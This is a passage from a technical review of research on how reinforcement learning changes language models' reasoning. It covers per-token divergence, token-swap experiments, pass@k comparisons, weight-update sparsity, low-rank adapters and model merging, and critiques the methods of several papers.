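A difference too small to count at one position can become large when repeated at thousands. Because log-probabilities add up along a response, so does the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities. Averaging over responses written by the RL model gives

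KL(P‖Q) = Σ E[ KL(pₜ‖qₜ) ]

P and Q are the RL model's and the base model's distributions over complete responses, and pₜ and qₜ are their next-token distributions at position t. E is the average over preceding text generated by the RL model. This identity, the chain rule for KL divergence, is exact and includes every position, whether or not it passes a threshold.

Suppose a response has 5,000 tokens, with a divergence of 0.5 nats at each of 100 positions and 0.001 nats at each of the other 4,900. The 100 positions add up to 50 nats, and the rest add 4.9. Even if the two models agreed exactly at the 100 positions, a response sampled from the RL model would be, on geometric average, about 134 times as probable under the RL model as under the base model.

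A KL divergence of 0.001 nats at one position is a very small change, roughly equivalent to two equally likely tokens shifting to 52 and 48 percent, or one token's probability rising from 1 to 1.5 percent. But if the probability of "wait" rises from 1 to 1.5 percent at 1,000 positions, the model will write it about 15 times there instead of 10. A reader might well notice the increase, even though the JS divergence at each position is about 0.0003 and the base model's most likely token stays the most likely throughout.

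The sampling settings determine whether such a shift appears in practice. At a position where one token has a probability of 0.985, sampling with a top-p of 0.7 always draws that token and never "wait", so the truncated divergence of zero accurately describes the model's output. Without truncation, sampling can produce the extra draws of "wait". A census on truncated distributions therefore compares the two models under one sampling setting and may miss differences that appear under another.

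A low threshold at each position doesn't guarantee a small total difference. An appendix to *Sparse but Critical* uses the chain rule to show that ignoring every position with a KL divergence below the threshold leaves a total difference of at most the threshold times the number of ignored positions. With a threshold of 0.1 nats and 4,900 ignored positions, that bound is 490 nats. According to the appendix, the actual total should be far smaller when the models are close, but establishing that requires adding up the small divergences, not just counting the large ones.

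JS divergences cannot be added in this way, because the limit of log 2 also applies to distributions over complete responses, and the values at each position in a long response can easily add up to more. The exact rule replaces the equal average of the two models at each position with a weighted average, where the weights depend on how likely each model was to write the preceding text. JS therefore works well for finding individual changes, but KL is better for measuring their total.

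By the same arithmetic, a base model may rank each token of a solution near the top and still have almost no chance of writing that particular solution. This limits what follows from the finding that new choices were already plausible. In the example, the 100 conspicuous changes might all promote the base model's second choice. None would be surprising alone, but their combined 50 nats make the RL model's response about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the RL model as under the base model, again as a geometric average. This doesn't show that training created a new ability, because the base model might still solve the problem in other words or by another route.

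## Whether the changed positions produce the accuracy gain

The accuracy gain could come from thousands of differences too small to be counted as changes, while the large changes affect only wording. Counting the positions that training changed therefore doesn't show that they produce the gain. To test whether they do, *Sparse but Critical* has either the original or the trained model write a response, and takes the token from the other model wherever the two differ strongly.

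### The swap test

The test has a primary model, which writes by default, an intervening model, a divergence threshold and a budget of swaps. It generates a response as follows:

1. Both models compute their next-token distributions for the text so far.
2. If the JS divergence exceeds the threshold and the budget isn't used up, the software draws the next token from the intervening model, which counts as one swap.
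3. Otherwise it draws the token from the primary model.
4. It appends the token and returns to the first step. Once the budget runs out, the primary model finishes the response alone.

In the forward test, the base model is primary and the RL model intervenes, and in the reverse test they exchange roles. The paper also counts effective swaps, which exclude those where both models drew the same token. The table gives averages per response for Qwen2.5-32B on AIME 2024, with a limit of 8,000 tokens.

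| RL model | Tokens inserted | All swaps | Effective swaps | Effective share of tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | RL tokens into base text | 75 | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% → over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base tokens into RL text | 51 | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| DAPO | RL tokens into base text | 410 | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% → over 44% |
| DAPO | Base tokens into RL text | 258 | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% → under 8.5% |

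On AIME 2025, 13 effective swaps per response raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3 percent to over 14 percent, slightly above SimpleRL's 12.7 percent. With only 30 problems, a difference of little more than one percentage point is too small to show that the base model with swaps is better than SimpleRL.

With no threshold and no budget, the test would turn one model into the other, so some recovery is certain and only its speed is informative. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of swaps in the forward test and fell almost as steadily in the reverse test. Even the first few swaps made a measurable difference, although the primary model wrote everything after them. *Sparse but Critical* concludes that the gain is spread over many decisions. But the smooth curves could also come from a single decisive swap in each response, because the average would still rise gradually if that swap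 came third in one response and thirtieth in another.

The counts also depend on the threshold, which the team set separately for each model, direction and test, using values from 0.03 to 0.1 for the Qwen models, so DAPO's larger number of swaps is only roughly comparable with SimpleRL's.

As a control, the team inserted DAPO's tokens at random positions in the base model's text. Accuracy rose slowly, as expected, since the two models barely differ at most positions, so most random swaps change nothing. A stricter test would have compared equal numbers of swaps that changed the text.

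Even a few swaps can convey enough information to specify an answer. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, which takes about 10 bits to specify, and 38 choices between two tokens can convey up to 38 bits. The forward test shows that the base model can complete a solution once the RL model has made certain choices for it, but not that the base model could have made those choices itself.

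In the reverse test, most of the inserted tokens were plausible, and some would look interchangeable to a human reader. Accuracy may have dropped because the RL model's own choices at these positions produce the gain, or because the model continues badly from text it would not have written. The forward test supports the first explanation, because the RL model's tokens helped a different model in that test.

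### The greedy version on MATH-500

Akgül and colleagues ran a simpler test on MATH-500 with four pairs of base and RL models. The base model generated text by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Wherever the RL model's most probable token differed, they used that token instead. Accuracy exactly matched the RL model's in all four pairs, which they take as evidence that a few token choices cause the entire gain.

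The exact match follows from the procedure. At each position, either the two models agree or the software inserts the RL model's token, so both models continue from the same text. The finished response is therefore the RL model's own greedy response. (The texts could differ only if the software skipped the rare cases where the RL model's token was outside the base model's top five.) Recovery would be just as perfect if the models disagreed at 90 percent of positions, so the experiment can measure only how often they disagree along the RL model's response.

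The control, which inserted a random alternative from the base model's top 20 at the same positions, did no better than the base model and often did worse. But a random top-20 token is usually implausible. The RL model's new choices had an average rank between 2 and 2.4, while a random alternative from the top 20 has an average rank of 11. If two tokens share 95 percent of the probability and eighteen others share the rest, the control picks one of those eighteen about 95 percent of the time. The result therefore shows that implausible tokens don't help, which is unsurprising. A fairer control would insert another token that the base model considers likely.

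An entropy-gated variant is more informative because its result isn't fixed in advance. It uses the RL model's most likely token wherever the base model's entropy exceeds 1.2 nats, slightly more than the entropy of three equally likely tokens. Everywhere else it keeps the base model's most likely token, even where the RL model's differs. This variant affected between 1.2 and 8.3 percent of tokens. It matched the RL model's accuracy for the GRPO version of Qwen2.5-7B, came close for the PPO version, and clearly improved on the base model in the other two pairs.

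So disagreements at confident positions contributed little to the score in the 7B models. This may not hold for a model trained with DAPO, which changes many confident predictions. None of the four pairs includes such a model. The gate also only locates the positions, and the RL model is still needed to supply the tokens.

### Separating the opening, the commitment and the choice

A sampled version of the test avoids the circularity and has better controls. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 responses to each. They inserted the RL model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. About 96 percent of the text was still randomly sampled from the base model, so accuracy could have fallen well short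 of the RL model's.

| How the response was generated | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's first choice at later disagreements | 14.7% |
| RL model's first choice at every disagreement | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

The swaps recovered 90.5 percent of the gain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77 to 109 percent. Every swapped response began with "Alright", the RL model's usual opening, and forcing that word alone recovered about a third of the gain. That estimate is rough, because forcing "Alright, I" gave only 11.6 percent and the base model's score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent from run to run.

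The third row of the table is the control that the random top-20 test lacked. Swapping in the RL model's choice at a disagreement both stops the random sampling and changes which token comes next. Using the base model's top-ranked token instead only stops the sampling, and it raises accuracy by just 1.5 points over the opening alone. The RL model's choice adds another 3.7 points, so the particular token matters, even when the alternative is the one the base model ranks highest.

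Most of the useful changes don't look like strategic decisions. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 correct swapped responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. Ordinary content words made up 74.7 percent of the replacements, while openings and words of reflection such as "Wait" made up 2.6 percent. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule reduced the base model's accuracy to 4.5 percent. These percentages don't measure how much each replacement contributes, so a few instances of "Wait" in the right places could matter more than hundreds of paraphrases.

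The swaps also made the responses longer. The base model alone averaged 3,248 tokens per response. With the swaps, the average rose to 6,217, close to the RL model's 6,504, even though the base model still wrote almost all of the text.

### ReasonMaxxer: correcting uncertain positions from fixed samples

If a base model only needs correction at its uncertain positions, a much cheaper kind of training might achieve it. Akgül and colleagues built ReasonMaxxer to test this:

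1. The base model writes 20 responses to each of 150 mathematics problems. The method keeps 50 problems with both right and wrong responses, for a total of 1,000 responses.
2. It computes the base model's entropy at every position and marks those above a threshold, usually a few percent of the tokens.
3. Each response gets an advantage, calculated within its problem as in GRPO. At marked positions, training makes tokens from right responses more probable and tokens from wrong responses less probable.
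4. At all other positions, a KL penalty holds the model close to the base model.
5. Training makes one pass over the data. It changes only a small adapter, a set of added weights, and leaves the original weights alone.

The next table shows average scores on six mathematics tests, with estimated training costs in brackets. The RL models are public models that other groups trained from the same base models.

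| Base model | Base score | RL models | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | 28.7% ($200), 24.6% ($1,200) | 28.2% ($4) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 41.0% ($600), 48.5% ($6,300) | 47.2% ($5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | 40.9% ($5,737), 43.6% ($103,000) | 44.0% ($25) |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | 40.6% ($4,600) | 47.6% ($4) |

The gains over the base models are large for so little training, but the comparison with RL is weaker than it looks in the table. For Qwen3-4B, the whole advantage over RL comes from two competition tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, on which the RL model scored 2.1 and 5.0 percent, well below its own base model. On the other four tests the RL model was ahead, with an average of 59.2 percent against 57.2. The RL model solved 75 percent of MATH-500 problems but only 5 percent of AMC problems, so it may be failing because of something other than poor reasoning, such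 as the format of its answers.

The 32B comparison has a similar problem. The SimpleRL model scored 6.7 percent on AIME 2024 in the ReasonMaxxer paper and 25.5 percent in *Sparse but Critical*. ReasonMaxxer's 11.7 percent is higher than the first score but less than half the second. The two papers used different evaluation settings, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the RL baselines may well be capable of more than the ReasonMaxxer paper reports. That paper also doesn't compare ReasonMaxxer with a DAPO-trained model.

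Calling the method RL-free is also debatable. ReasonMaxxer raises or lowers a token's log-probability in proportion to its response's advantage, as GRPO does in its first update after sampling. It drops the repeated cycle of generating and updating, but it keeps the reward and the model's own successes and failures. The wrong responses were important, since Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 29.8 to 50.2 percent on MATH-500 with the full method but only to 39.8 percent when it trained on right responses alone.

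ReasonMaxxer therefore shows that a single round of reward-based correction at uncertain positions can produce gains comparable to those of some full RL runs. It doesn't show that choosing uncertain positions matters, because performance was similar over a wide range of entropy thresholds, and Akgül and colleagues report no version trained at random positions or at all positions. The small set of well-chosen problems could explain the result as easily as the entropy gate.

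### Weighting the advantage by divergence

*Sparse but Critical* tried to use divergence during training itself. It multiplied each token's advantage in DAPO by

w = 1 + s·[σ(α·KL) − ½]

where KL estimates how far recent updates have moved the distribution at that position, and σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals ½ at zero. With s = 0.3 and a positive α, the weight grows from 1 to at most 1.15 at positions that are changing a lot. With a negative α, it falls at those positions to no less than 0.85.

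Over three runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, emphasising the fast-changing positions raised the average score on three competition tests from 42.5 to 45.1 percent, and emphasising the slow-changing ones raised it to 44.9 percent. Because opposite weightings had nearly the same effect, the gains are poor evidence for the idea that a few tokens drive most of the improvement, though the paper cites them as support for it.

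### The case that RL selects: pass@k

Many researchers also conclude from sparse changes that RL selects among solutions the base model could already produce and teaches it nothing new. They reason that training alters few positions and mostly promotes tokens that the base model already ranked highly. The title of Akgül and colleagues' paper calls RL "sparse policy selection, not capability learning". Swap tests can't establish that conclusion, because the RL model supplies the inserted tokens. A more direct test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem and check whether it ever succeeds.

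The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 5 percent of attempts and another in 1 percent, and RL raises the first rate to 60 percent but reduces the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 3 to 30 percent. With 256 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92 percent chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96 percent, while the RL model's cannot exceed 50 percent.

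Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. RL models did better with few attempts per problem, but their base models caught up at tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva test, a 32B base model was about 9 points ahead of its RL version at 128 attempts. In another experiment, RL raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily declined. A base model could also solve almost all the AIME 2024 problems that its RL version could solve.

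At large k, a model can reach the right number by luck despite wrong reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution from the base model for five of the six AIME 2024 problems they could judge. The curves also crossed in programming, where lucky guesses are much less likely because a solution has to pass a set of tests.

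Lower entropy explains only part of why the RL models do worse than their base models at large k. Raising the temperature until an RL model's entropy matched its base model's helped slightly, but the base model still did better. A model trained on a stronger teacher's solutions beat its base model at every k, so comparing models at large k can detect when training broadens the range of problems a model can solve.

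The paper also claims that the RL model's reasoning paths already exist in the base model's output distribution. It bases this claim on perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. On two AIME problems, the RL model's responses had perplexities under the base model as low as those of the base model's more typical responses. But an average over thousands of tokens can hide a few crucial ones. In the earlier 5,000-token example, the 50 nats from the changed positions average out to 0.01 nats per token, which changes the perplexity by only about 1 percent.

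### The case that RL can teach

The ranks of individual tokens can't establish selection either, because token probabilities multiply along a response. Suppose a solution depends on 20 choices, and the base model makes each of them correctly 30 percent of the time. Every correct token may be the base model's second choice, but the model will get all 20 right only about once in 29 billion attempts. If training raises each probability to 90 percent, the model succeeds in 12 percent of attempts. It can now solve a problem that it practically never solved before, even though training introduced no unfamiliar tokens.

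*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a version of this view, arguing that RLVR improves small steps the model can already perform and combines them into long reasoning paths that were previously absent. But the toy calculation assumes only one route to the answer. A real problem may have many, and tests by Yue and colleagues show that the base model often finds one at large k. The possibility of composition is a reason not to infer selection from token ranks, but only a test can show whether composition happens in a given training run.

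A second reply concerns problems that the base model never solves. Standard GRPO learns nothing directly from a question when every rollout is wrong. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts will contain a right answer only about once in 600 groups. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new reasoning therefore give no learning signal. On this account, the ceiling found with standard RLVR comes from the choice of training problems, and a curriculum can raise it by ordering problems so that easier ones prepare the model for harder ones. Since all positions share the same weights, practice on solvable problems can in principle help the model solve problems it previously could not.

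Researchers also disagree about the effect of longer training. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged RL expands what a model can solve, while Yue and colleagues leave open whether larger runs would eventually surpass the base model. *Sparse but Critical* describes a DAPO run on Qwen3-32B-Base that stalled at 57 to 60 percent on AIME 2024 between about steps 80 and 180, then climbed above 70 percent. The run took over 140,000 GPU-hours to reach about step 500, so most researchers would have stopped long before. This is a reason not to judge RL by short runs, but the result is for average accuracy, and a late gain could still come from selection.

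### Where the dispute stands in 2026

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, a February 2026 survey, calls the question unresolved. It also reports an argument that RL can't expand a model's abilities because it never introduces tokens outside the base model's distribution. But softmax gives every token in the vocabulary some probability, so no training method can introduce a token from outside the distribution. The argument would therefore also rule out the real gains in ability that the survey credits to distillation.

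Experiments by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026 complicate both positions. They first tested the simplest form of selection, in which RL only makes the base model's most probable responses more probable. They used power sampling, which draws responses roughly in proportion to the base model's probability raised to the fourth power. On MATH-500 it recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the RL gain in three pairs of models, and on AIME it brought no consistent improvement. This sharpening alone therefore doesn't seem to explain the gain, although the sampler also worked poorly on long responses and more often produced no final answer. RL could still be selecting among the base model's responses if it favours correct ones over merely probable ones.

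They then gave each model many more attempts at the 120 AIME problems. "Swapped" here means the RL model supplied the token wherever the two models' first choices differed.

| Models | Generated by | One attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | RL model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | Swapped | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
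| Qwen3-8B | Base model | 19.8% | 38.6% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | RL model | 28.3% | 50.1% | 66.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | Swapped | 27.2% | 51.7% | 72.5% |

As in the earlier results, the RL models lost their lead over the base models by 256 attempts. But the swapped responses, which use the RL model's choices at about 4 percent of positions, kept most of the accuracy and solved more problems than either model. For Qwen3-4B, they led the RL model by 6.1 points (confidence interval 0.8 to 11.0) and the base model by 5.9 points, with an interval that just includes zero. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response, with the odds set to match the swapped responses' accuracy on one attempt, reached only 61.5 percent at 256 attempts.

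A low pass@k for an RL model therefore doesn't mean its token choices are useless for the problems it fails. The swapped responses were also more varied than the RL model's. Among 16 responses to a problem, they had 9.7 different openings on average, compared with 3.2 for the RL model and 15.6 for the base model. The RL model's loss at large k may come from this reduced variety, though Zhang and colleagues don't claim to have shown that. They also don't claim that RL created new reasoning paths, since the swapped text comes from two models and 256 attempts can't reveal everything a base model can write.

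*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* proposes that RL has extended a model's abilities if the model can solve problems it did not solve before training, given the same large number of attempts. This criterion is workable, but a fair test would draw fresh responses from both the base and trained models after choosing the problems, because the base model would solve some of them by luck in a second set of attempts.

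## How many stored weights change

A researcher can measure update sparsity, the share of weights that training leaves unchanged, without generating any text. Mukherjee and colleagues measured it for ten pairs of public models and found that between 68.5 and 96.0 percent of the weights were unchanged after training. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with GRPO for about 8,000 steps directly from a pretrained model, kept 86.0 percent of its weights unchanged. SFT left only 6 to 15 percent unchanged. Six of the ten models learned from fixed sets of good and bad answers instead of their own rollouts, so most of the ten results don't concern RLVR. An appendix also lists a model at 53.2 percent, well below the range in the main text.

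The unchanged weights were spread evenly across the layers and the matrices within each layer, except that the layer normalisation weights, a small set that rescales the signals inside the network, hardly changed.

A count at the end of training can miss weights that changed and then returned to their original values. In 21 checkpoints from a run with PRIME, an RL method that adds token-level rewards, about 20 percent of the weights ended with a new value, another 8 percent changed but returned, and 72 percent never differed from the start. The weights in this last group, which Mukherjee and colleagues call untouched, may still have received a gradient at every step. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), bf16 rounds away any update smaller than roughly 1/256 of the weight, which leaves the stored value unchanged.

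### What a fixed tolerance misses

Mukherjee and colleagues' tolerance of 0.00001 is too coarse for small weights, because bf16 values are not evenly spaced. For a weight between 2^e and 2^(e+1), the gap to the next value is

spacing = 2^(e − 7)

Stored values near 0.01 are 0.000061 apart, so even the smallest possible change exceeds the tolerance. Near 0.001 they are 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. A weight near 0.0001 can move through 20 successive values, or about 10 percent of its size, without counting as changed.

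The appendix repeats the measurement with a tolerance a thousand times tighter, which is close to requiring identical values.

| RL model and training method | Unchanged within 0.00001 | Unchanged within 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | 87.6% |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus-2 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |

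At a tighter tolerance, the share of weights counted as changed rises from 4 to 28 percent for the sparsest model but barely moves for DeepSeekMath. The appendix has no figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero at that tolerance, so its reported share of unchanged weights, 86.0 percent, may be too high by an unknown amount.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, replace the fixed tolerance with a relative one. A weight w counts as unchanged if its new value w′ satisfies

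|w′ − w| ≤ 0.001 · max(|w|, |w′|)

Two different bf16 values always differ by at least 1/256 of the larger one (about 0.4 percent), so only identical values pass. The paper also warns that a fixed tolerance can report changes that don't exist, as when 1024.001 becomes 1024.002 and bf16 stores both as 1024. This can't happen when both models are already in bf16, where a fixed tolerance can only make the update look sparser than it is.

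By the relative test, between 36 and 92 percent of weights stayed the same in 12 RL checkpoints, compared with between 0.6 and 18.8 percent in three SFT checkpoints. The lowest RL figures, 36 and 38 percent, come from long training runs of a 1.5B model on a mixture of mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. The highest comes from a 30B model.

Most of these checkpoints differ from those in the earlier study, so the lower figures are not due to the test alone. *Sparsity Curse* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows a cleaner comparison because it applied the earlier study's fixed tolerance to two of the same models. It found 77.4 percent of weights unchanged in DeepScaleR and 70.3 percent in DeepCoder, while the relative test gives 53.8 and 45.5 percent. The fixed tolerance therefore counted about half of the changed weights as unchanged.

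In most comparisons, RL leaves far more weights unchanged than SFT does. However, Wu and colleagues measured one SFT model with 60.4 percent of its weights unchanged and one RL model with only 46.5 percent unchanged. The training data may matter as much as the algorithm.

### Retraining only the changed weights

If only a minority of weights change, training that minority alone might be enough. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with PRIME and with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two given answers. They trained all the weights and recorded which ones changed. They then repeated the training from the same starting model, with the same data and settings, but set the gradient to zero for the weights that had not changed the first time.

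The second model did at least as well as the first on every test. With DPO, it averaged 41.9 percent over five tests, compared with 40.3 percent for the first model. With PRIME, it scored 72.2 percent on MATH500, compared with 69.8 percent. The MATH500 gain is 12 problems out of 500, which is within sampling error, so the results are stronger evidence that the second model matches the first than that it outperforms it.

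The paper also makes the stronger claim that the two procedures produce nearly the same weights. At the usual tolerance, 94.0 percent of the weights agreed for DPO and 90.5 percent for PRIME. Much of this agreement is guaranteed, because the second run froze weights that had ended the first run at their starting values. If the DPO run left 81 percent of the weights unchanged, as in the public Tulu model, then only about two thirds of the remaining weights agreed. The same calculation for PRIME, with 77 percent unchanged, gives about three fifths.

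At a tolerance of 0.0001, all the weights matched. The training settings suggest that all or nearly all weights would match in almost any two runs. The learning rate is roughly the most that AdamW, the usual optimiser, moves a weight in one step, and both experiments used a rate of at most 0.0000005. At that rate, a weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move by 0.0001.

The batch sizes and numbers of passes imply roughly 2,100 steps for DPO and 3,500 for PRIME, assuming about 270,000 preference pairs and 15,000 mathematics problems. A weight that moved the same way at every step of the PRIME run could travel 0.00175, so the settings alone don't guarantee agreement. But gradients from different batches are noisy. If each step went in a random direction, a weight would typically end about

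0.0000005 × √3,500 ≈ 0.00003

from its starting value, and two unrelated runs would typically differ by about 0.00004. For DPO, which has fewer steps and a falling learning rate, the typical difference would be about 0.00002. On this estimate, even the untrained model would agree with the trained one at nearly every weight. (Weights larger than 1/64 are a partial exception. Their bf16 spacing exceeds 0.0001, so agreement there means identical stored values, but most updates are too small to change such weights at all.)

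Perfect agreement at 0.0001 is therefore weak evidence that retraining the subset recovers the same model. The paper doesn't report how closely two full runs with different seeds agree, which would be a useful control.

The experiment also offers no immediate saving, since the list of weights to train comes from a completed full run.

### Choosing the weights in advance

Later studies chose the trainable weights before training. Zhang and colleagues used Fisher information to rank the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by how strongly a small change in each affects the probabilities of the model's own responses. Training only the top 0.1 percent kept 85 percent of the improvement on MATH-500, and the top 5 percent kept 99 percent. Over four training seeds, these subsets did substantially better than random subsets of the same size.

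Zhu and colleagues trained a much larger subset, 74 percent of the weights. They froze the rest, which were the large weights that contribute most to a simplified, low-rank version of each matrix. After 500 steps, training this subset gave an average of 58.4 percent over four mathematics tests, compared with 58.6 percent for full training and 56.9 percent for a random subset of the same size. The advantage over the random subset comes almost entirely from the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The two subsets tied on MATH-500, and the random one scored slightly higher on AMC.

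Training a small random subset of the weights can match full training. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) trained only a random 1 percent of the weights in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They tried 20 selections, any two of which had almost no weights in common. Nearly all matched or beat full training on arithmetic, mathematics or sorting tasks. Performance collapsed only when the trainable share fell to around 0.01 percent or less.

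This result needed a learning rate 100 times higher than in full training, and training with random subsets broke down more often. The higher rate may explain why random subsets did so well here but worse than the Fisher selection in the other study, although the models and tasks also differed. Even if training only the weights that changed matches full training, other weights might have worked too. Mukherjee and colleagues did not retrain a random subset of the same size, so their experiment doesn't show how much the choice of weights mattered.

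### Full-rank updates and low-rank adapters

Another way to restrict training is to limit the rank of the update. Let ΔW be the change in one weight matrix. Singular value decomposition writes it as a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern is the product of a column and a row of numbers, and σ gives its strength. The rank is the number of patterns with nonzero strength. Mukherjee and colleagues found that updates averaged more than 99 percent of the maximum possible rank.

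A sparse update can easily have full rank. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, changing only the diagonal alters 0.02 percent of the entries, but the update has a rank of 4,096. An update can also change every entry and have a rank of one, as when it adds the same nonzero number to each.

A small adapter may still be able to reproduce what RL does, even though RL's updates are full rank. An adapter of rank r adds the product of two thin matrices to the original matrix, and that product can hold at most r patterns. For the matrix above, a rank-32 adapter needs about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, and a rank-1 adapter needs about 8,000.

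Yet such adapters often suffice. Akgül and colleagues attached a rank-32 adapter to the attention layers of each base model in their four pairs of base and RL models. They trained each adapter to imitate the paired RL model's next-token distributions on that RL model's own responses to 100 problems. The adapters had 0.27 to 0.49 percent as many weights as the base models, and the adapted models matched the RL models' accuracy on MATH-500 and on grade-school problems. Akgül and colleagues conclude that the adapter captures everything RL changed in the model's output, but equal accuracy on two mathematics tests doesn't establish that. The adapted models could reach the same scores with different responses, or behave differently on other subjects.

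An adapter can also learn directly from the reward. Zhu and colleagues cite a report by John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab that found RL with low-rank adapters, even rank 1, can match full training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that adapters can approximate the small adjustments RL makes, at least in short runs. In their experiments, an adapter variant that starts from the strongest patterns in the pretrained matrix brought no clear gain and often collapsed at higher learning rates.

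The two findings are compatible because weak patterns count toward rank as much as strong ones. Suppose an update has one pattern of strength 1 and 4,095 patterns of strength 0.001. Its rank is 4,096, but the first pattern accounts for 99.6 percent of its squared size. Rounding errors alone can add thousands of weak patterns. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026), a study of models that accept images, reports that the strengths fall off steeply in the middle and later layers, so a few patterns dominate.

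A more direct test is to delete the weaker patterns. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) keeps only the strongest pattern in each matrix and scales it up to the size of the whole update. A follow-up, *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), describes the resulting model as practically equal to the full RL model in reasoning and adds that including more patterns makes little difference.

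If the strongest pattern holds a tenth of the update's squared size, the scaling makes it about three times as strong as in the trained model. The result then shows that one amplified pattern per matrix is enough to produce the gain, but it leaves open whether the other patterns also contributed in the trained model.

Adding an adapter's update to the original matrix would generally change nearly every entry before rounding. Similar accuracy can therefore come from a sparse, full-rank update or a dense, low-rank one. Neither the number of changed weights nor the rank of the update measures how much the model's behaviour changed.

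### Overlap between runs

Although many subsets can work, ordinary training tends to change some of the same weights each time. Mukherjee and colleagues ran DPO twice with different seeds, and each run changed 36.7 percent of the weights. Of the weights that changed in one run, 60.5 percent also changed in the other, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance. When they varied the seed, the data and the algorithm together, 59.1 percent of the weights that changed under DPO also changed under PRIME, compared with 23.0 percent by chance.

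Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained with RL from the same 1.5B model, using different data and algorithms. They measured the Jaccard overlap, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. The overlap was about 0.58 in the one layer block they report, compared with about 0.43 expected by chance. By the same measure, the two DPO seeds have an overlap of 0.43, compared with 0.22 expected by chance. The overlap is higher for the 1.5B models partly because more of their weights changed.

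The changes were also unevenly distributed within each matrix, forming stripes along certain rows or columns. These stripes appeared in most of the five runs. In a separate run, the same rows and columns stood out at steps 240, 720 and 1,200.

Chance is a weak baseline here because small weights change more easily in bf16, so two runs with nothing else in common would tend to change the same small weights. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than chance predicts. A stricter baseline would draw random weights with the same distribution of sizes as the weights that changed.

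Overlap also doesn't show whether two runs move a weight in the same direction. In figures from Wu and colleagues for two 7B models that started from the same base, training changed 14.3 percent of the weights in one and 23.3 percent in the other. The two runs had 11.5 percent of weights in common, more than three times the 3.3 percent expected by chance, but about half of these shared weights moved in opposite directions, as expected by chance. This fits the paper's finding that the two updates are nearly orthogonal in every layer, meaning their directions are almost unrelated.

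### Merging RL models

Model merging combines the changes from several trained models without further training. The simplest version averages the weights of two models with the same base. Wu and colleagues found that merging RL models usually made them perform worse, even though sparse changes might seem easy to combine because they leave most weights unchanged. Their results for 7B models on the MATH benchmark are below. The base model of the RL pairs scored 71.5 percent.

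| Pair | Separate models | Averaged weights | SAR-Merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL: MATH-RL and Oat-Zero | 72.5%, 80.1% | 63.0% | 70.8% |
| RL: MATH-RL and GPG | 72.5%, 77.6% | 63.3% | 68.5% |
| RL: Oat-Zero and GPG | 80.1%, 77.6% | 60.8% | 68.6% |
| SFT: Aryabhata and Satori | 71.5%, 45.5% | 71.9% | not tested |

Averaging left all three RL pairs worse than the untrained base model, so merging did more than dilute their gains. Dilution could explain much of the loss in the smaller models, because averaging halves any change that only one model made, and merging one pair of 1.5B models kept about half of their average gain on MATH.

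The contrast with SFT rests on only one pair of SFT models at each size. Merging the 7B pair raised the score on grade-school problems to 94.2 percent, from 86.8 and 86.2 percent for the separate models. The merged 1.5B model, however, scored 3.7 points below the average of the two original models on MATH.

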